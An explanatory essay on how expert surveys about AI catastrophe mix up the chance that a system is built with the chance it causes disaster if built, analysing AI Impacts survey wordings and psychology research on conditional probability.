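# Will It Be Built, and How Dangerous Would It Be? Conditional Questions in Expert Surveys

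## The two questions and the probabilities that answer them

Researchers have been asking experts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade, and two kinds of question recur. The development question is whether, or by when, somebody will build a given system, such as a machine that can do any job a person can do. The danger question is how likely a catastrophe is if that system exists. The answer to each is a probability. Readers often see only one answer and mistake it for the answer to the other question, or to both.

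Suppose a town is considering a dam upstream of a village. One engineer doubts that the council will ever find the money, and thinks the design is so poor that the dam would probably burst if it were built. Another expects construction to start next spring and trusts the design completely. Knowing whether an engineer expects the dam to be built doesn't tell us how safe they think it would be.

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an answer to the danger question. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay answering one of the book's critics, restates the thesis as a claim about what follows if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with modern methods. A person could accept that claim and still expect that nobody will build superintelligence. The book's reviewer in Lawfare thinks the thesis is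 unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI pursue what its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Someone could answer all three and still not know whether such a system will be built.

### Four probabilities and two rules

D is the event that the system is built, and H is the event that the catastrophe occurs. The answer to the development question is P(D). The answer to the danger question is P(H given D), the probability of catastrophe assuming that the system is built. This is a conditional probability, and the assumed event, D, is its condition. The joint probability, P(D and H), is the chance that the system is built and catastrophe follows. The unconditional forecast, P(H), is the overall chance of catastrophe, which already allows for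 the possibility that the system is never built.

It helps to count. Picture 1,000 equally likely futures. The system exists in 900 of them, and 45 of those 900 end in catastrophe. The joint probability is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%. The conditional probability is 45 out of 900, or 5%, because assuming that the system exists means leaving out the 100 futures without it. The product rule connects the two:

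P(D and H) = P(D) × P(H given D)

Neither factor can exceed 100%, so the joint probability cannot exceed P(D) or P(H given D). Someone who gives a 2% probability to the system arriving and a 3% probability to it arriving and causing a catastrophe has made a mistake, regardless of what happens. Probabilities that follow rules of this kind are called coherent.

To get from there to the unconditional forecast, one has to add the futures in which the system never arrives and catastrophe comes anyway:

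P(H) = P(H given D) × P(D) + P(H given not D) × P(not D)

Suppose the council is 60% likely to build the dam. The village has a 2% chance of a serious flood with the dam and a 10% chance without it. P(H), the probability of a serious flood, is then 1.2% plus 4%, or 5.2%, and more than three quarters of that comes from the case without the dam. If H instead includes only floods from a burst dam, and these account for the whole 2%, the no-dam term is zero because there is no dam to burst, and P(H) equals the joint probability, 1.2%.

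Multiplying the two probabilities gives the total probability of a harm only when that harm can come from the system in question and from nothing else. "Catastrophe caused by this system" meets that condition, but "human extinction" does not, because a nuclear war or a pandemic could also cause it. "Catastrophe caused by AI" falls in between, because an AI well short of the system the development question describes might still help somebody engineer a virus.

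### Same product, opposite opinions

Expert A gives the system a 90% chance of existing and a 5% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. Expert B says 9% and 50%. In this example, only the system can cause the catastrophe.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| P(D) | 90% | 9% |
| P(H given D) | 5% | 50% |
| System and catastrophe | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| System, no catastrophe | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| No system | 10% | 91% |

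A and B both arrive at 4.5%, but A thinks the system will be built and will be fairly safe, while B thinks it would be very dangerous but probably won't be built. The 4.5% alone can't show which view someone holds, because it is consistent with any value of P(H given D) between 4.5% and 100%.

Which number matters depends on the decision. A government or company choosing whether to build the system needs the danger answer, and should compare it with what happens if nobody builds. Its own forecast of P(D) doesn't help, because it is deciding whether to bring D about. For this decision, advice from A and B would differ by a factor of ten. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and finds that, if only people already alive count, even a high chance of catastrophe is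 often worth accepting. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the way he frames the choice, in which the patient compares the risk of dying in surgery with the risk of dying without it and doesn't need to forecast whether the surgery will take place.

How much to prepare depends on the joint probability. Suppose a safety measure would halve the danger if the system arrives, but has to be paid for today. It would cut the chance of catastrophe from 4.5% to 2.25% for both A and B, so they should be willing to pay the same amount. If payment can wait until the system is close to being built, their positions differ again. A will almost certainly have to pay, for a reduction from 5% to 2.5%. B will probably never have to pay, but if B does, the reduction will be from 50% to 25%.

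Neither expert has given a date, so we can't tell from their answers how urgently to act. A's 90% could cover the next ten years or the next two hundred.

### Who answers, and about which machine

A survey that collects probabilities like these is a form of expert elicitation. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan says the method seeks carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. He thinks it can help when a decision cannot wait for the science, but should not be used as a cheap substitute for research. The probabilities report a person's belief, but Morgan insists that they cannot be arbitrary and must obey the laws of probability, which is again the requirement of coherence. He also wants experts to give numbers instead of words, because people interpret the words differently. Members of a committee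 advising the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by a factor of ten thousand on the lowest probability that "likely" could mean.

He cautions that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more one should ask whether anybody has real skill at predicting it. This applies particularly to the development question, because whether a machine will exist by some date depends on budgets and laws as well as engineering, and machine learning specialists have no special training in budgets or law.

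Surveys of hundreds of experts need a summary figure. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. Real answers about AI catastrophe are lopsided in much the same way. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers one such question and got a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Morgan would generally prefer to show the whole range, because combining the answers of experts who picture the world differently may produce a figure that matches nobody's opinion.

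Much of this literature uses the term high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In the AI Impacts surveys, which include the work by Grace and colleagues, HLMI means that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", except for tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. The researchers told respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI can count as achieved even if employers still use people.

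Other surveys have used the same initials for different thresholds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and later acknowledged that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) deliberately made that wording stricter, requiring machines to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked part of its sample about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

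A less demanding definition of the system makes P(D) higher, since a machine that outperforms workers at everything also matches typical workers at most things. It may well make P(H given D) lower, because a machine that only matches typical workers seems less able to overpower people. The product rule therefore requires the same definition in both factors. If P(D) comes from a survey with a less demanding definition and P(H given D) from one with a more demanding definition, the product will probably be too large.

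### The time limit belongs to both questions

The same goes for dates. "Will this system ever exist?" draws a higher probability than "Will it exist by 2040?", and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an idea of the difference. The institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outdo a top-tenth professional at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when it would happen, assuming it does, and the median expert answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

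The probabilities for those years are conditional, so they need to be multiplied by 80%. This gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. The same panel can look doubtful or confident about AGI, depending on whether one quotes its figure for 2039 or for 2100. The typical expert's unconditional probability of AGI reaches 50% some years after 2050.

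A longer time limit can raise P(D) and the joint probability but cannot lower them. Katja Grace uses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey methods to argue that if the chance of extinction from AI within 100 years is 5%, the chance of it ever happening must be at least 5%. P(H given D) can rise or fall with a longer limit, because the danger may depend on when the system arrives. A late arrival leaves more time for safety research, and may also mean different people are in charge. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that if AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2035, China might by then be the frontrunner, or other companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leading firms.

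So P(H given D) is an average over possible arrival dates, weighted by how likely each one is. Take an Expert C, who divides the future like this:

| Arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Danger if it arrives then | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 2040 to 2100 | 50% | 8% | 4% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | | |

If the questions are about a system that arrives by 2100, C should answer 80% to the development question and 12.5% to the danger question, which is the 10% joint probability divided by 80%. If the limit is 2040, C should answer 30% and 20%. Multiplying the development answer for one date by the danger answer for the other gives the wrong joint probability. For 2040, 30% times 12.5% gives 3.75%, which is too low because C believes 6%. For 2100, 80% times 20% gives 16%, which is too high because C believes 10%.

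Suppose news persuades C that progress is faster than expected, so C moves 20 percentage points from the later period to the earlier one. P(D) by 2100 is still 80%, and C's view of the danger at any given date hasn't changed, but P(H given D) rises from 12.5% to 15.5%. A survey's answers about danger can therefore change from one year to the next entirely because respondents changed their minds about timing. Nobody can check for this unless respondents were asked about danger date by date, and Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, knew of no earlier survey that had done this.

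In practice, the two questions sometimes have different time limits. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023) sets out two questions for an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The first asks for the probability that somebody develops AGI by January 1, 2043, and the second for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over an AGI system if AGI arrives by 2070. Both are good questions, but their answers cannot be multiplied to get the joint probability, because the second also covers systems that arrive between 2043 and 2070. A reader who wants the joint probability first has to find a P(D) for 2070. The contest sets no deadline for the catastrophe itself, which is sensible, since a limit of 2070 on both events would leave out a system that arrives in 2069 and causes a catastrophe two years later.

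### How the answers get mixed up

The main errors come from inferring one answer from the other. Expert B gives the system only a 9% chance of existing, but about a 50% chance of causing disaster if it is built. Someone who hears only the first number may wrongly conclude that B is relaxed about AI. People make the opposite mistake when they take alarm about a system as a prediction that it will soon arrive.

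Or a reporter writes that B sees a 50% chance of catastrophe, leaving out the condition attached to that estimate. B's all-things-considered probability is less than a tenth of that. In both cases, the public receives a merged answer, which is one number or label treated as an answer to both the development question and the danger question.

Errors in combining the two probabilities are harder to spot because the arithmetic looks correct. The probabilities may refer to different systems or dates, or the calculation may leave out harm that would occur without the system. Someone may also discount twice by mistaking B's 4.5%, which already includes the 9% chance that the system is built, for the probability of catastrophe if it is built. Multiplying by 9% again gives about 0.4% instead of 4.5%.

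## How survey wording states, hides or changes the condition

A few words in a survey question decide whether an answer is a P(H given D) or a P(H), so the condition can be lost before a reporter sees the number. AI Impacts, for example, asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in the later rounds it deliberately worded the catastrophe question in several ways.

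The newest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a comparable loss of power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers varied widely, with a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th percentile of 25%, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

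The same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years sooner than the 2023 estimate. That date has a condition of its own, and the question behind the 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't mention HLMI. The two results therefore don't show that HLMI is as likely as not by 2042 and would then bring a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### What the timing question assumes

Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when dating HLMI, so the 50% is also a conditional probability. A respondent might give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 under that assumption, but also see a 10% chance that a war or a pandemic wrecks science before then, which would cut HLMI's chance to 10%. This person's unconditional probability is 90% × 50% plus 10% × 10%, or 46%. The correction would be larger for someone who thought a disruption was more likely.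 Grace and colleagues don't report how likely respondents thought a disruption was, so a reader can't make the correction for the group.

It's also unclear what counts as a disruption. A treaty halting AI research might count. A disaster caused by an AI weaker than HLMI surely would, so the timing answers exclude futures in which such a disaster happens before HLMI is built.

Another mismatch is that respondents estimated when HLMI would become feasible, but the danger question has them assume that it exists. If a laboratory could build HLMI but a government forbids it, HLMI is feasible but does not exist and cannot cause harm. The product rule therefore requires the probability that HLMI exists.

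AI Impacts also asked a separate group when "full automation of labor" would arrive, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date was 2116, against 2047 for HLMI. Portfolio reports that in 2024 it was 2098, against 2042 for HLMI. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, one would expect full automation to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or earlier.

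Only the HLMI version included the instruction about undisrupted science, and Grace and colleagues mention this difference in their preprint as a possible cause of the gap. It seems unlikely to explain much of the gap, since respondents would have to expect disruptions bad enough to delay the halfway date by two generations. People given the occupations version also had to begin by estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to go. The researchers' testing of the questions also suggests that some respondents may have been thinking of actual adoption, despite the instructions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which of these is responsible.

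The form of the question has a large effect on the answers even when the event and the condition stay the same. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and gave a number of years for each, while the other half received numbers of years and gave a probability for each. In 2023, the time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

Some respondents also misunderstood what they were estimating. Grace and colleagues threw out answers from 206 people in 2023 who had said an event was less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. They also dropped answers that added up to 100% if the same person had made the first mistake elsewhere. These people had probably treated 10, 20 and 50 years as separate periods and divided the probability among them. AI researchers can also misread a condition that the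 wording only hints at, since some misread a plain question about dates.

### Four wordings of the danger question

The HLMI question was the only one in the 2023 survey that respondents couldn't skip, so everyone who got far enough answered it. It begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run overall impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the last kind. Because the wording states the condition, the percentage assigned to "extremely bad" is a P(H given D). Even people who had answered "never" when asked to date HLMI had to assume it would exist and say how it would turn out, as sceptics should have to do when a survey asks about danger.

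Near the end of the survey, each person received one of three further questions at random. About half got the broad question, on the probability of "future AI advances causing" human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It did not specify HLMI or any other system. Some AI advances are practically certain, so the answer is an unconditional forecast of catastrophe from AI. That forecast already allows for the chance that progress stalls and for what governments may do. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that some optimistic forecasters may expect regulation to prevent the disaster, in which case their optimism is no argument against regulating.

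About a quarter of respondents got the control question, which has the same outcome but gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Taken literally, the answer is a joint probability that advanced systems appear, that people are unable to control them, and that this inability causes the catastrophe. But the wording doesn't mark the first two steps as uncertain, so respondents may assume them, just as most of us would assume the driver is drunk if asked how likely a driver's drunkenness is to cause an accident.

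The remaining quarter got the 100-year question, which is the broad question with "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts introduced it in 2023. The results for both years, from the journal article and the preprint by Grace and colleagues, are these:

| Question | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 answers | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (extremely bad impact) | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
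| Broad | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 100-year mean is slightly below the broad mean, as it should be if the answers are consistent. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that almost nine tenths of the risk falls within the next century. But the gap is small and could be due to chance, because different people answered the two questions.

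The 100 years start on the day of the survey, so the answer depends on both when dangerous systems arrive and how dangerous they are. AI Impacts avoided this in a different set of questions by counting the years from HLMI, so respondents could answer without any opinion about when HLMI will come. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological improvement two years after HLMI and an 80% chance thirty years after it.

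Adding a single word to a question can introduce a new condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, which reused the broad question but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded". Anyone who took this to mean that nobody slows AI down was giving a forecast conditional on that, which we should expect to be higher than an all-things-considered forecast. The mean before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The study gives the wording as one reason for the difference, but also notes that the audience had chosen to attend, that they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced during the more than two years between the surveys. We therefore can't tell how much of the 34-point gap comes from the parenthesis.

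### A part that came out larger than the whole

Any catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances, but AI advances could cause one without any loss of control, if people used an obedient AI to start a war or make a virus. The control question therefore covers only part of what the broad question covers, and its answer should be no higher. In both 2022 and 2023, its median was twice the broad question's. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so something must have pushed up the answers to the control question.

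The medians, 5% for the broad question and 10% for the control question, exaggerate the difference in answers. People like round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so the median tends to be one or the other. In 2023, 47% of those who got the broad question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who got the control question.

The rise between 2023 and 2024 looks much the same. When the three wordings are pooled and weighted by the number of answers, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. The median of all 1,489 answers in 2024 was 10%, as the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports. The pooled mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, so a headline that their estimate had doubled would be accurate about the median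 but would badly overstate the change in opinion.

The means do differ. In 2023 the control question's mean was 3.2 percentage points higher than the broad question's. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance, is about 1.2 points here, so the gap is 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than two. The 2022 groups were much smaller, but the difference went the same way.

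One possible reason is that some respondents took the inability to control AI as given. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if that happens. The joint probability is 10%, and the expert adds 2% for other routes, such as deliberate misuse, so they should answer 12% to the broad question. They should answer 10% to the control question, but will answer 25% if they read it as "given that we can't control it". If a third of such experts read it that way, the control question's average is 15%, which is higher than the broad question's 12% even though the broad question also covers the other routes.

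The spread of the answers fits this account. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the broad question and 29 for the control question. We would expect this unchanged spread if a minority gave much higher numbers while everyone else answered as before.

It also fits another explanation. Naming a specific route to disaster may remind people of something they overlooked when the question mentioned only "AI advances". To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask one random group how likely it is that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and another how likely catastrophe is if they are unable. If answers to the second question were close to those already on record, that would favour the conditional reading. The evidence so far is consistent with both explanations, and each could be true of different respondents.

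The ambiguity weakens one argument in AI Impacts' account of its methods. AI Impacts reasons that if some people give at least 5% to a more specific version of the risk, the group as a whole must think the general risk is at least 5%. This follows only if respondents treated the specific version as part of the general one. Someone who answers 10% on the assumption that control has already failed may put the general risk at 2%. The conclusion still holds, because the median answer to the broad question was also 5%.

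### Assuming HLMI made the number smaller

The other puzzle is that in 2023 the mean answer was 9% when respondents assumed HLMI and 16.2% when they didn't. Assuming that the most powerful system under discussion exists should raise the probability of catastrophe, if it changes it at all. If only HLMI could cause the catastrophe, dividing the second figure by the first would give P(D), but the result is 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

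So either respondents think other AI systems are dangerous too, or the questions measure different things. The rule for the unconditional forecast shows how much risk would have to come from futures without HLMI. If P(D) is 90%, HLMI contributes 90% × 9%, or 8.1 points, to that forecast. The remaining 8.1 points must come from the 10% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to cause a catastrophe in 81% of those. If P(D) is 50%, the figure is about 23%. These estimates are rough because they treat the averages as one person's answers.

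An 81% chance of catastrophe without HLMI is less absurd than it sounds, because the futures without HLMI include those in which a weaker AI destroys civilisation before anyone builds HLMI. Many systems would count as weaker, since HLMI has to beat human workers at every task, including physical ones. A system that could break into any computer and talk anyone into anything would not qualify if it couldn't wire a house. Still, respondents would have to believe that half of all the danger comes from systems that fall short of HLMI.

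The 2022 figures make this harder to accept as the main explanation. That year the HLMI mean was 14% and the broad mean was 15.7%, only 1.7 points apart. By 2023 the HLMI mean had dropped five points, while the broad mean had barely changed. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have persuaded respondents that AI could do serious harm well before HLMI. But for the broad mean to stay nearly the same, the risk they added for weaker systems would have to equal, almost exactly, the risk they subtracted for HLMI.

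Differences in who answered also can't explain the gap. Nearly everyone answered the HLMI question, and a random half of the same people were asked the broad question. The gap is 7 points, while the standard error of the broad mean is about 0.6 points.

The outcomes differ in wording. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment, which would make the HLMI answer higher. The wording helps explain why it wasn't higher only if respondents took extinction, the example given in that option, as the threshold and counted a future in which people survive without power as "on balance bad". The "on balance bad" answers could have included such futures, since the median academic gave that option 15%. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind, and that some of them wrote about risks other than extinction in their comments. The HLMI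 question also concerns the overall impact, so a respondent who expects HLMI to cure most diseases but push people out of every important decision might rate it neutral.

The answer format may also affect the results. Someone with no idea how likely extinction is can write 50% in a single blank, but may well put 20% in each of five boxes that must add up to 100%. The boxes thus pull down the highest answers and leave the low ones alone, which would lower the mean but not the median. The 2023 results fit this pattern. Both medians are 5%, but only about one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad impact of HLMI a probability of 25% or more, whereas a quarter of those who got the broad question answered at least 19%. As noted above, the format of the timing question doubled the predicted time to HLMI, so an effect of this size would not be surprising.

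The order of the questions may have added to it, because the single blank came near the end, after many respondents had spent several minutes on questions about AI safety or frightening scenarios.

The small gap in 2022 is evidence against all of these. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the year before, so the boxes should have had the same effect then. Only 149 people answered the broad question in 2022, and the standard error of their mean is 1.8 points, so the true gap that year could have been as large as five points, closer to seven but still below it. The 2023 survey also drew on four more venues, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

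The boxes and the different outcomes probably account for most of the 2023 gap, and weaker AI for some of it. The fall in the HLMI mean from 14% to 9% is unexplained. The anonymised answers are public, and nearly everyone who finished the survey answered both the HLMI question and one of the other three. Someone could count how many people gave the smaller number when assuming HLMI, and check whether they are the ones who wrote 50% in the blank. Until then, the difference between 9% and 16.2% shouldn't be read as the effect of assuming HLMI, because too much else changed between the two questions.

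### Asking how much concern a scenario deserves

In another part of its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". It didn't ask how likely the scenarios were. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

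This question is designed to combine likelihood and severity in one answer. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both, and that their results can't distinguish between these reasons. Expert B, with a P(D) of 9% and a P(H given D) of 50%, might tick "extreme concern" because of the 50% or "a little concern" because of the 9%. Expert A, with 90% and 5%, might tick "extreme concern" because of the 90% or "a little concern" because of the 5%.

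The ranking of the scenarios is easy to misread for the same reason. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information, and fewer than half did so for scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals. Deepfakes already exist, so a respondent only has to judge how bad they are. For a catastrophe from badly set goals, a respondent also has to judge whether such an AI will be built within thirty years. Respondents who gave the AI scenarios a lower rating therefore don't necessarily think such an AI would be safe, or even that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

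Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That question was open-ended and the sample was different. As Portfolio notes, the result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously while putting other problems first day to day. For example, a researcher who gives human extinction a 10% chance but works on deepfakes all week could honestly name deepfakes as their main concern.

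## How respondents understand an "if" question

Respondents may not give a conditional probability even when a survey states its condition plainly. To estimate P(H given D), they have to set aside every future in which the system never arrives and judge the danger in the rest. Psychologists have found that many people don't do this. Even people who follow the instruction can do so in two ways, which sometimes lead to very different numbers.

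### Two answers from one pack of cards

Most of the experiments use cards. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told people how many cards of each kind a pack contained, then asked how likely an "if" statement was to be true. López-Astorga, Ragni and Johnson-Laird (2021), in *The probability of conditionals*, a review of this research, describe a pack with 1 yellow circle, 4 yellow diamonds, 16 red circles and 16 red diamonds. The statement was "If the card is yellow then it has a circle printed on it". One of the five yellow cards has a circle, so the conditional probability is 20%. One of the 37 cards is a yellow circle, so the joint probability is less than 3%. Half the participants based their answers on the conditional probability, and most of the others used the joint probability.

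Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003), in *The Meaning(s) of "If"*, put a similar task to 2,255 people online. One of their imaginary packs had 2,000 cards:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 90 | 10 |
| Letter B | 950 | 950 |

The statement was "If a card has an A, then it is red". Of the 100 cards with an A, 90 are red, so the conditional probability is 90%. The joint probability is 90 out of 2,000, or 4.5%.

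Suppose each card with an A represents a future in which the system exists, and each red A represents one in which it causes a catastrophe. An expert with these beliefs gives the system a 5% chance of existing and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does exist. If this expert answers the danger question with the joint probability, the survey records 4.5%, which looks like the answer of someone who isn't worried about the system.

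The same mistake has little effect on the answer of an expert who expects the system to arrive. If P(D) is 90%, the joint probability is nine tenths of the conditional probability. If some respondents make this mistake, the survey will therefore understate mainly how dangerous the doubters think the system would be. People who doubt that the system will arrive may then seem more likely to think it safe.

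Oberauer and Wilhelm also asked directly how likely a card with an A was to be red. For the "if" statement, 52% of respondents gave exactly the same figure as for that direct question, and 10% gave exactly the same figure as for the joint probability. The other 38% matched neither, perhaps because the question about the statement was odd. Respondents were asked how likely the statement was to be true of ten cards drawn at random. Taken literally, the statement is true unless one of the ten is a blue A, so the answer for the pack above is about 95%.

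Age and practice both seem to affect how people answer. López-Astorga and colleagues report that 23% of adolescents gave the conditional probability in Oberauer and Wilhelm's research, compared with 52% of adults. In an experiment with dice, the share rose from about 40% at the start to about 80% by the end, and people who gave the joint probability answered faster. López-Astorga and colleagues take this to mean that the joint probability is the quick, intuitive answer, because people given an "if" statement first think of the case in which both parts are true. Survey respondents usually answer the danger question only once, without practice.

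The wording of the question also affects how people answer. In another experiment from the review, three cards (a 3, a 6 and an 8) lie face down and Paolo takes two. Vittorio says that if Paolo has the 8, then he has the 3. When the experimenters asked how likely Vittorio's assertion was to be true, 50% of participants gave the joint probability, which is one third, and 42% gave the conditional probability, which is one half. The experimenters chose this roundabout question because people who thought aloud about a more direct one immediately turned it into a request for the conditional probability.

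That is encouraging for the HLMI question, in which AI Impacts tells respondents to assume HLMI exists and then asks about outcomes. AI Impacts doesn't ask how likely the sentence "if HLMI exists, the outcome will be extremely bad" is to be true, and there is also a philosophical reason to avoid asking that. Lewis (1976) proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* that, trivial cases aside, no meaning of "if" can make the probability that such a sentence is true always equal the conditional probability.

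Even a direct question doesn't fully prevent the problem. Oberauer and Wilhelm's participants gave somewhat higher answers to the direct question about cards with an A when red As made up more of the whole pack, although the correct answer was the same.

### From cards to real events

These were ordinary participants solving toy problems, and the packs gave them every number they needed. Nobody can count the futures that contain HLMI.

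Some evidence suggests that people do better with familiar causes and effects. In *The probability of causal conditionals*, Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues used "if" statements about causes, such as a prediction that Adidas would sell more of its new football boots if more stars wore them. The answers followed the conditional probability, and López-Astorga and colleagues note that no reliable group of participants gave the joint probability. But the participants also had to divide 100% among the four combinations of the two events, which may have helped them distinguish the possibilities.

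Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Naive Probability*, ran a study closer to a technology survey, asking 43 people online about 12 pairs of real possibilities. For example, they asked how likely it was that advances in genetics would end the shortage of replacement organs within 15 years, assuming that millions of people would be living past 100 in less than five years. Khemlani and colleagues think that people answer such questions by starting from the event's unconditional probability and adjusting it up or down. On 63% of trials the answer fitted an adjustment of about 12.5 percentage points, and on 41% it fitted a calculation from the participant's other answers. Both tests were easy to pass, and some answers passed both.

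This habit would make a danger estimate too low. If an expert gives the system a 20% chance of existing and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the overall chance that it causes one is 12%. If the expert starts from 12% and moves up one step, they will answer about 25% instead of 60%. As with the joint probability, the error is largest for people who think the system is unlikely.

An assumption can even move the average in the opposite direction from the one expected. For six of the pairs, separate judges had said that the assumed event would make the other event more likely, but participants' mean answer for the other event was 39% with the assumption and 43% without it. Khemlani and colleagues suspect that participants disagreed with the judges about some pairs, so the result doesn't prove that participants mishandled the assumption. Still, it makes it less surprising that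 the mean in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was lower when respondents assumed HLMI.

Of the 43 participants, 42 gave an incoherent set of answers at least once. Expertise in probability may not help much in noticing such incoherence. Khemlani and colleagues asked 30 cognitive scientists who had published on probability what limits P(A) and P(B) place on P(B given A), and only a handful knew. These limits mean, for example, that somebody who gives the system an 80% chance of existing (D) and catastrophe a 10% chance overall (H) cannot put P(H given D) above 12.5%, because the probability of both would then exceed the 10% given to catastrophe.

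That poll tested knowledge of a rule, not how experts answer a survey in their own field. No experiment seems to have given AI researchers differently worded "if" questions about AI, so we don't know how many of them report a joint probability or a slightly adjusted forecast.

### The conjunction fallacy

Reporting the joint probability instead of the conditional one makes the answer about danger too low, but people also overestimate the joint probability itself. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken, very bright woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it,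 an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

They found the same pattern among 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

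The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, which makes the break easier to imagine. Naming a loss of control may have had a similar effect in the AI Impacts survey, where the median answer was 10% for the question that named it and 5% for the broader question.

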